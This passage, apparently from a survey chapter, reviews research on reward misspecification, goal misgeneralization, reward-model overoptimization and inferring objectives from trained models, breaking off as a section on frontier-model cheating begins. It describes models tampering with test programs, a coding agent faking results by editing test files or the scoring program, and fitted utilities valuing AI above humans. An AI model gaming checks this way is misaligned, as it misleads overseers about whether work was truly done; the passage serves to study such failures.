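An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even when the specified reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

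On the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" reward exactly the same behavior, so the STARC distance between them is zero, and an agent that reaches the end perfectly has zero backward error relative to both. On the test levels, the agent's backward error stays at zero for reaching the end but becomes positive for getting the coin, a difference that could not have been measured on the training levels.

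When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often in testing. An agent that always ran to the end would have missed the coin in at most 2 percent of training levels, lowering its average reward by at most 0.2. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level taught the agent to find coins anywhere. A different kind of agent, in *CoinRun* (2023), learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without any information about rewards there.

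Even "reach the end" only approximately describes what the agent optimized, because the two networks used in its training fit different objectives. One chose actions, and the other estimated how promising each situation was. Langosco and colleagues built levels with a final wall that the agent could walk through. The second network gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far.

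In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Choosing by color or by shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for color must have come from the network and the training method.

### Hand-made proxies and larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used the wrong measure, such as average speed instead of commute time, and one measured speed on only part of the road. They then trained networks of different sizes, the largest with between 100 and 10,000 times as many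 parameters as the smallest.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly. In one traffic task, cars merged onto a highway and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but the average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp remained stuck there.

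Only the size of the network changed at each of these jumps. The rewards stayed the same, so no measure of the distance between them could have predicted when the jump would happen. The kind of flaw may matter too. Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four and wrong measures in three out of four, but nine examples chosen by researchers are too few to establish a pattern.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the correlation between proxy and true reward predicts harm. They computed it over 30 runs of a policy, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward was highest. Optimizing the proxy caused no harm in the most strongly correlated pairs and the most harm in the negatively correlated ones. Between these extremes, it often lowered the true reward despite a clear positive correlation.

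Comparing policies instead of rewards didn't work reliably either. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by how much their actions differed from those of a small, trusted network. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### The angle between two rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared the proxy and true rewards using a STARC metric, the angle between the two rewards after canonicalization. The angle is 0 degrees when both rewards rank policies in the same order and 180 degrees when they rank them in opposite orders.

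They generated small random worlds with up to 512 states and drew pairs of random rewards. For each pair, they blended the two rewards in different proportions to get proxies at various angles from the true reward. Then they optimized each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward was lower at full optimization strength than at some weaker strength.

In another set of random worlds, the angle between the proxy and the true reward explained only 8 percent of the variation in how far the true reward fell. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let each policy be a point in a square with sides of length 1. Training starts at the bottom left corner and follows a proxy that points 20 degrees above the horizontal. It reaches the right side at a height of 0.36, then climbs that side to the top right corner. Two possible true rewards are both 40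 degrees from the proxy.

| Direction of the true reward | True reward on reaching the side | True reward at the top corner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees below the horizontal | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 60 degrees above the horizontal | 0.82 | 1.37 |

The angle is the same in both cases, but the last part of training does harm in the first and a lot of good in the second.

If designers know only that the angle is at most $\theta$, they can stop training as soon as some true reward within that angle would start to fall. A step in a direction $\varphi$ away from the proxy raises the proxy at $\cos\varphi$ times the fastest possible rate. The true reward may be another $\theta$ further away, and it falls if the total exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

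$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|M R_1\|.$$

Here $J_1$ is a policy's value under the proxy $R_1$, and $\eta_i$ lists how often $\pi_i$ takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. $M R_1$ is the proxy after removing the parts that add the same value to every policy. For an angle of 40 degrees, training stops when the proxy rises at less than 64 percent of the fastest rate. Along the side of the square it rises at 34 percent of that rate, so training stops there. Stopping avoids the loss of 0.22 in the first case but gives up a gain of 0.55 in the second.

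In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. In the worlds with random transitions, the median loss was only about 0.1 percent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average loss of 10 percent. The guarantee also depends on a correct upper limit for the angle, which designers would have to estimate, for instance from expert judgments. Designers don't make mistakes by blending in a random reward, so the 19.3 percent figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

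### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers often choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in behavior they have already seen. For example, average speed is a good sign of short commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalize this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

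They prove a bound on the true reward of any new policy $\pi$ that visits only states and actions the reference policy also visits. If we measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. In these units, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus an error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A new policy spends its time differently, which can change the average error by at most that standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This factor magnifies the error much as a condition number would.

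Even a high correlation guarantees little about unusual behavior. If the correlation is 0.9 and a policy always does something the reference policy does 1 percent of the time, $\chi^2$ is 99, and the proxy must rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement. If the reference policy does it once in 10,000 times, the proxy must rise by almost 44 standard deviations.

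The bound is a reason to maximize the proxy minus a penalty of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this form on a chat model, a small tomato-watering game, and three of the tasks from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the true reward at the best of several penalty strengths.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
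|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

For traffic and insulin, training on the proxy with the penalty achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward, but for the pandemic it achieved only about a tenth. These results are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward. Calculating the theoretical strength instead requires $r$, which designers don't know exactly either.

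RLHF usually penalizes a policy for taking different actions from the reference policy in each state, but not for reaching different states. In the insulin task, a policy trained with this penalty did slightly worse than the reference policy. Giving a little less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions, but over time it pushes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chat model that gives a single response, it makes no difference whether the penalty is on actions or states.

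*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that distance from the starting policy is useful only when it is informative about the evaluator's error.

### Optimizing a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the learned reward models used in RLHF. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

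They then optimized each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. In both cases the gold reward rises and then falls. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

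If the gold rewards were normally distributed and the proxies' errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would never fall. The fall is therefore evidence that the proxies had errors of another kind.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their size helped to predict the peak. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies hold up equally well under optimization if they predict the labels equally well. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that proxies with similar accuracy could lead to different amounts of over-optimization. Accuracy also doesn't determine how quickly training improves the true reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model at either level can train a policy much more slowly than one at the other. This happens when the slower model gives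 nearly equal scores to the policy's initial responses.

Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the larger model did not exploit it more, unlike the larger networks in the traffic task. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They tried only these two sizes, and warned that models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy might not follow their formulas.

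KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same change in gold reward. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

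$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by just 37 percent.

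To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. The highest gold reward increased roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This relationship explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation with clean labels and about 95 percent after they added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

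Gao and colleagues point out that a gold model also can't reproduce the errors people make when a response only appears to do what they want.

### Planted flaws in rewards for language models

In recent experiments, researchers deliberately make the program or model that checks a language model's answers less accurate. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the checker rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones at rates the researchers control. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training improved the model's accuracy when $J$ was positive and lowered it when $J$ was negative, with a sharp transition at zero.

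A STARC distance would have predicted this transition. If the error rates are the same for all answers, the average reward is some constant $c$ for a wrong answer and $c + J$ for a correct one. For any positive $J$, the average reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Error rate with equally many correct and wrong answers | STARC distance from the true reward |
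|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.1 | 45% | 0 |
| 60% | 70% | −0.1 | 55% | 1 |

The checkers in the last two rows have similar error rates but opposite effects on training. The checker in the last row is wrong almost half the time, yet its distance from the true reward is the same as a perfect checker's.

When $J$ is exactly zero, the reward gives the model no information about which answers are correct. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards still improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families did not improve similarly. Since the random reward favored no answer over any other, the improvement must have come from the interaction between the training algorithm and what the model could already do.

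Random errors average out over many attempts, but a real checker tends to make the same mistake every time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code while randomly changing test results. It drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, and it notes that such errors do not represent persistent blind spots. For the same reason, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticizes earlier claims that training can tolerate 40 percent random errors. It found that methods meant to stabilize training did no better than basic GRPO on a dataset with real errors.

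$J$ can be misleading when an error is persistent. Suppose a checker is always right, except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. If one in 1,000 of the model's wrong answers contains the phrase at first, $J$ is 0.999. Once the model has learned to use the phrase every time, the checker accepts every answer and $J$ is zero, even though the checker hasn't changed.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted persistent biases in a model that grades answers. A bias toward certain wording and a bias toward self-praise both led to failure on two datasets, with the biased score rising while the unbiased score leveled off or fell. Two other combinations of bias and dataset caused no such failure, and the time before failure began varied widely among the rest. The paper attributes these differences to how hard each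 bias was for the model being trained to discover. Models that exploited a bias did worse on tests similar to their training, but some hardly declined on a general benchmark, so that benchmark alone could fail to reveal the problem.

Gains in a flawed reward can come mostly from bad answers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning. A more reliable judge rejected a larger share of the answers whose proxy reward had risen than of all answers.

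All of these researchers understood the flaw well enough to build a correct reward for comparison. Flaws in real rewards often go unnoticed, and experiments with planted flaws can't show how common those unnoticed flaws are or how easily a model would find them.

What a model learned before reinforcement learning can also determine whether it exploits a flaw in the reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa (2026) gave models mathematical puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the test program. When 1 percent of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed tampering, the models learned to tamper, and the behavior resurfaced during reinforcement learning. This fits the theorem by Shang and colleagues that errors about responses a model rarely gives have little effect at first. A few examples can make such responses common enough for training to reinforce them, even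 if the flaw in the reward does not grow.

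## Objectives inferred from trained models

In the experiments with planted flaws, the researchers knew the true objective because they had written it. For most trained systems, nobody knows the effective objective in advance, so researchers have to infer one from behavior before they can measure the backward error. An exact formula for this inference exists for language models trained with a KL penalty.

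### The reward implied by a policy

Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, as in ordinary RLHF. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + C.$$

The first term is called the implicit reward. The constant $C$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the formula can only be used to compare responses to the same prompt.

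For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the trained model gives the better response 99 percent of the time. The implied difference in reward is $0.1 \times \log 99 \approx 0.46$. If the specified difference was 1, the best policy would give the better response 99.995 percent of the time, so training stopped short of the optimum.

We can make the trained policy optimal by lowering the reward for the better response by 0.27 and raising the reward for the other by 0.27, so the backward error is 0.27. The regret, including the penalty, is 0.0044. The backward error was half the regret in a choice without a penalty, but here it is about 60 times the regret. Moving the last percentage point of probability gains almost nothing, but the reward difference would have to be much larger to make that move optimal.

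The formula doesn't depend on how the policy arose. Any policy that gives every response a nonzero probability is optimal for the reward that the formula defines from it. Even a network with random weights is optimal for its own implicit reward. Having an implicit reward is therefore no evidence of having a goal, which is the triviality objection again.

The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference model had given the better response 99.9 percent of the time, the same trained policy would have an implied reward difference of −0.23. The policy would still give that response 99 times out of 100, but its implicit reward would be higher for the other one. An outsider computing a backward error this way needs the right reference model, the right $\beta$, and a training method to which the formula applies. GRPO, for instance, converges to a different relation between policy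 and reward.

### How well implicit rewards generalize

Some developers train models by fitting the implicit reward directly to people's comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares such rewards with explicit reward models that started from the same language models and used the same data and loss. The explicit models compute their scores from the network's internal representation of the whole response instead of from the response's probability.

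In one test, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were reworded without changing their meaning, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one wording of "I agree" more likely takes probability from other wordings, including ones that mean the same thing.

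The difference was smaller on a large set of ordinary chat comparisons, and it reversed when the subject changed.

| Test responses, after training on chat | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had earlier found that implicit rewards consistently did worse. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards did better on mathematics and code here.

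They also trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time on new networks, but the models never produced a valid route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much training changed a response's probability, not on how large that probability is. If training makes a correct answer a thousand times more likely, from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its implicit reward rises by 0.69 at $\beta = 0.1$, but the model will still almost never give that answer. An implicit reward can therefore rank responses as the designers would even when the model's own responses are bad.

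### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

An implicit reward assigns a separate number to every possible text, which makes it hard to interpret. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a simpler reward function that explains the observed behavior. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied this method to models whose training reward they knew.

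In one study, researchers trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They paired toxic outputs from before this training with non-toxic outputs from after it, then fitted a new reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher. This reward was a linear function of a model's internal representation of the text. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.2 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5 percent for the larger one.

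This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers chose pairs that differed in toxicity, and so supplied the subject of the objective themselves. The inferred rewards also matched the labels slightly better than the original classifier did, so they are good classifiers but not exact copies of the training reward.

Training fresh models on the inferred rewards is a better test. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4 percent to 6.7 percent with the original reward and to 6.2 percent with the inferred one. For the larger model, the two rewards gave 22.2 and 22.3 percent, but it had started at 23.7 percent, so the original reward had barely changed its behavior.

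Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the smaller model's reward functions classified sentences about equally well but scored them quite differently, with some mostly punishing toxic text and others mostly rewarding non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety useful because a developer can choose among the versions. Some of the variety may be harmless, since scores of 10 and 0 rank two responses the same way as 0 and −10. A STARC distance would remove such differences, but the researchers compare only the raw scores.

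In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They started from a broad distribution over the weights of a linear reward and updated it in five rounds, each with new pairs of outputs from before and after training. The distribution narrowed in every round. They then trained models on the average reward from each round. Models trained on the first round's reward hacked it, avoiding toxic words by repeating themselves, losing the topic or breaking off. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did, without these problems.

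Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing as evidence that the objective is becoming identifiable. But in their statistical model, the best-fitting distribution can only get narrower as comparisons are added, even if the true reward isn't linear. The successful retraining is stronger evidence, though it covers only continuations of about 20 tokens and a single, fairly simple property. For helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the right response in only about 73 percent of pairs, and a model eight times as large did hardly any better.

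### Small errors in the assumptions

To infer a reward from behavior, one must assume how behavior arises from reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a slightly wrong assumption can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In numerical terms, the inference is not well conditioned in general.

One theorem covers every model of behavior in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. For any error in the observed policy, however small, two reward functions can be almost the maximum STARC distance apart and still produce policies that differ by less than that error. The simplest case is an agent that is nearly indifferent between two options. If it picks the first 50.1 percent of the time, we infer that it prefers the first, but if it does so 49.9 percent of the time, we infer that it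 prefers the second. Telling either figure reliably from an even split would take about a million observations.

Considering only large rewards doesn't avoid this problem in sequential settings, because potential shaping can make up nearly all of a reward function's size and leave only a tiny part that affects the ranking of policies.

Differences in reward are also hard to estimate from samples when the policy is nearly certain. Someone who samples 1,000 responses from the policy that is 99.995 percent certain will probably not see the worse response. They can then conclude only that the difference in reward is probably above 0.58, when it is really 1. Access to the model's exact probabilities solves this problem, but companies often don't provide it.

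As the earlier two-state example showed, rewards that fit the same behavior at one discount factor can differ greatly at another. Skalse and Abate proved that errors about how the world responds to actions are just as harmful. However small the error, the inferred reward can lie about 0.5 from the true one, a distance that corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 1,000 with a probability of 51 percent and −1,000 otherwise. The gamble is worth 20 on average, so the agent takes it. An analyst who believes the odds are even might infer that the first outcome pays −980 and the second 1,020, because those payoffs also average 20 at even odds. At the true odds they average 0, so a system trained on the inferred reward would refuse the gamble.

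Nobody would seriously propose such payoffs, and the theorems are about the worst case. A narrower class of rewards might exclude these examples, but the analyst must then check that it still includes the true reward. The results about discounting and how the environment responds to actions don't apply to a model that gives a single response, though they matter for agents that act over many steps.

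The inference can work well when its assumptions are true by construction. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies models that must choose between investments by producing a single token. A language model samples that token using a rule with the same form as a standard economic model of choice, so the researchers did not have to guess the agent's decision process. They trained an open model to each of two known levels of risk aversion, and their method recovered both precisely from choices the model had not seen in training. The method estimates what a model favors when it answers immediately, which may differ from what it chooses after reasoning.

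Without such knowledge, a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn the reward and the decision process together. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof of this by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. An agent that perfectly maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimizes the negative of that reward, and neither description is much simpler than the other.

### Afriat's efficiency index

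Economists can test whether a person's choices fit some objective without specifying that objective. They observe which bundle of goods $x_t$ a person buys at prices $p_t$. If another bundle $x_s$ would have cost no more, the person has revealed a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$. The choices are inconsistent if these preferences form a cycle in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it contains no such cycle.

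Real data usually contain a few cycles, so Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious they are. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, count a choice as revealing a preference only if

$$p_t \cdot x_s \;\le\; e\; p_t \cdot x_t.$$

The index, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains, is the largest $e$ for which the inconsistencies disappear.

Suppose a shopper spends 10 on each of two days. On the first day apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On the second day the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each day, the other day's basket would have cost only 8, so the choices contradict each other. The contradiction disappears once we ignore alternatives that cost more than 80 percent of what the shopper spent, so the index is 0.8.

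The index is similar to a backward error, but it changes the budgets instead of the objective. It measures the distance to the nearest behavior that fits some utility function, which may be unrelated to the intended one.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied the index to a language model and found its choices more consistent than those of human subjects, though sensitive to the wording of the questions. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on four models. Each model divided 100 points between two accounts 25 times, at different exchange rates. In one version, a coin flip decided which account paid out, and in the other, the second account belonged to another person. The table gives average scores over 100 runs.

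| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Averages in human studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.881 to 0.980 |
| Sharing | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

Random choices scored significantly lower than all four models. The two smaller models became less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions in one answer or pick from a list of options.

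However, an agent can score as perfectly consistent without looking at the exchange rates. If it always puts 50 points in each account, it scores exactly 1, because an even split maximizes the product of the two payoffs at any exchange rates.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of various ages, genders and occupations. These instructions didn't change the index, but in a separate set of games they did change what the models chose. The models stayed about equally consistent while their apparent objectives changed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing models in training by one minus the index. This penalty would encourage a model to have a consistent objective, whether or not that objective is good.

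### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked a much broader range of questions. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each option. For each model, they then fitted an average utility and a variance for every outcome to the observed choices. If the averages of two outcomes differ by $d$ and their variances add up to $v$, the model should choose the one with the higher average with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{v})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $d$ and $v$ are both 1, this probability is 84 percent.

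Larger models were more decisive and more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Preferences assigned by coin flips would form a cycle in 25 percent of triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, including some preferences that nobody intended, such as valuing AI systems above humans.

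The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the models rank outcomes in a stable order, but it does little to explain why. A program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would also produce no cycles.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the fitted utilities predict anything besides more answers of the same kind. They fitted utilities to seven newer models in the same way, and the utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Judges compared entries written for outcomes the model had ranked high with those written for outcomes it had ranked low.

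| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others are evidence that the models could vary the quality of their entries and didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. Perhaps the models treated the promised outcomes as fictional, or had learned to work equally hard whoever benefits, which most designers would welcome. In either case, the fitted utilities are not an effective objective for the writing tasks.

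*Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a utility to a fixed set of choices is the wrong test of coherence, because coherent values should extend to new cases. The paper uses 100 "ladders", each a series of cases that vary step by step, and compares every case with 30 other statements. If a model's values are coherent, its preference for a case should rise steadily along the ladder. The results cast doubt on whether current models are as coherent as earlier work had suggested. They also suggest that reasoning before answering matters more for coherence than model size.

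Inferred preferences can still be useful if they come from the right kind of choice. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from the choices they made when the consequences were uncertain. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

### Does the model represent an objective?

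All of these methods find an objective that fits a system's behavior, but they can't establish that the system contains one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They define a behavioral objective as roughly what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. A bottle cap has a behavioral objective, since it behaves as though its goal were to keep the water in, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

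An effective objective describes how a system behaves. Hubinger and colleagues worry about objectives that a system represents internally, because a system that searches can find new ways to achieve its objective in situations its training never covered. They argue that training may produce such systems because a general search procedure can be a compact way to perform well on many tasks. The internal objective may also differ from the training objective.

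Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues against assuming that a model trained with reinforcement learning will pursue reward. In the policy gradient methods used to train many models, reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the actions just taken, but the network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. Training therefore strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions, and these need not represent reward. The agent that ran to the end of each level instead of getting the coin is a simple example. A system that understands its own training could still come to pursue reward, but Turner's argument is that this shouldn't be presumed.

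Hubinger and Turner agree that a system can be trained on one objective and pursue another. It is an open question whether a particular system has a single represented objective or a collection of habits that happen to look like one.

Measures of goal-directedness make the as-if notion more precise. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) tests how well one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function with some level of success. For each achievable level of average utility, the method takes the most random policy that reaches it, then finds which of these policies best predicts the observed behavior. The score is that policy's improvement over random guessing, measured in log probability.

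In the earlier coding agent example, repairing, admitting failure and faking had utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the agent always repairs, it scores $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, the maximum for three options. If it always admits failure, it scores 0, because none of the candidate policies makes the middle option more likely than random choice would. If it always fakes, it scores 1.10 again, because the candidates include policies that minimize utility. A high score therefore means that the utility function predicts the behavior well, but the system may be acting to lower utility rather than raise it.

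A bad result can also come from lack of ability. If an agent tries to repair a program and fails, an analyst who thinks it could have succeeded may infer that it prefers broken programs. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by measuring the skills that a task requires and comparing the agent's performance with the best those skills allow. If random behavior succeeds 20 percent of the time, the agent's skills would allow 80 percent, and it achieves 50 percent, its goal-directedness is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.5. A backward error needs the same correction, or the analyst will mistake incompetence for a change of objective.

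These scores are still based on behavior, so a model with a sufficiently elaborate set of habits could score well. Blocking the usual route to a supposed objective while leaving another open can provide better evidence. Suppose a coding agent has always faked results by editing the test file. If that file is locked and the agent alters the scoring program instead, an objective like "make the tests pass" predicts the change better than a habit of editing test files. The evidence is strongest if nothing similar appeared in training, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

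Researchers can also look inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues report internal representations of the utilities they fitted, but information can be present in a network without guiding its actions. A more convincing experiment would change the representation and check whether the system's plans change to match. If the coding agent has an internal signal for whether the tests will pass, switching that signal on early should make it stop working, and switching it off should make it keep looking for other ways to pass. If only the agent's description of its progress changed, the signal would be a poor candidate for an objective. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) tried only to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, and described its results as inconclusive.

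## Specification gaming observed in frontier models

Released language models sometimes cheat by completing a task in a way that the people who set it didn't want or had forbidden. One can describe this behavior as the exact solution of a nearby objective, such as "pass these tests" instead of "write correct code". That description fits only if the behavior is optimal for the substitute objective and the substitute is close to the intended one, and evidence from current models casts some doubt on both conditions.

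### How often current models cheat

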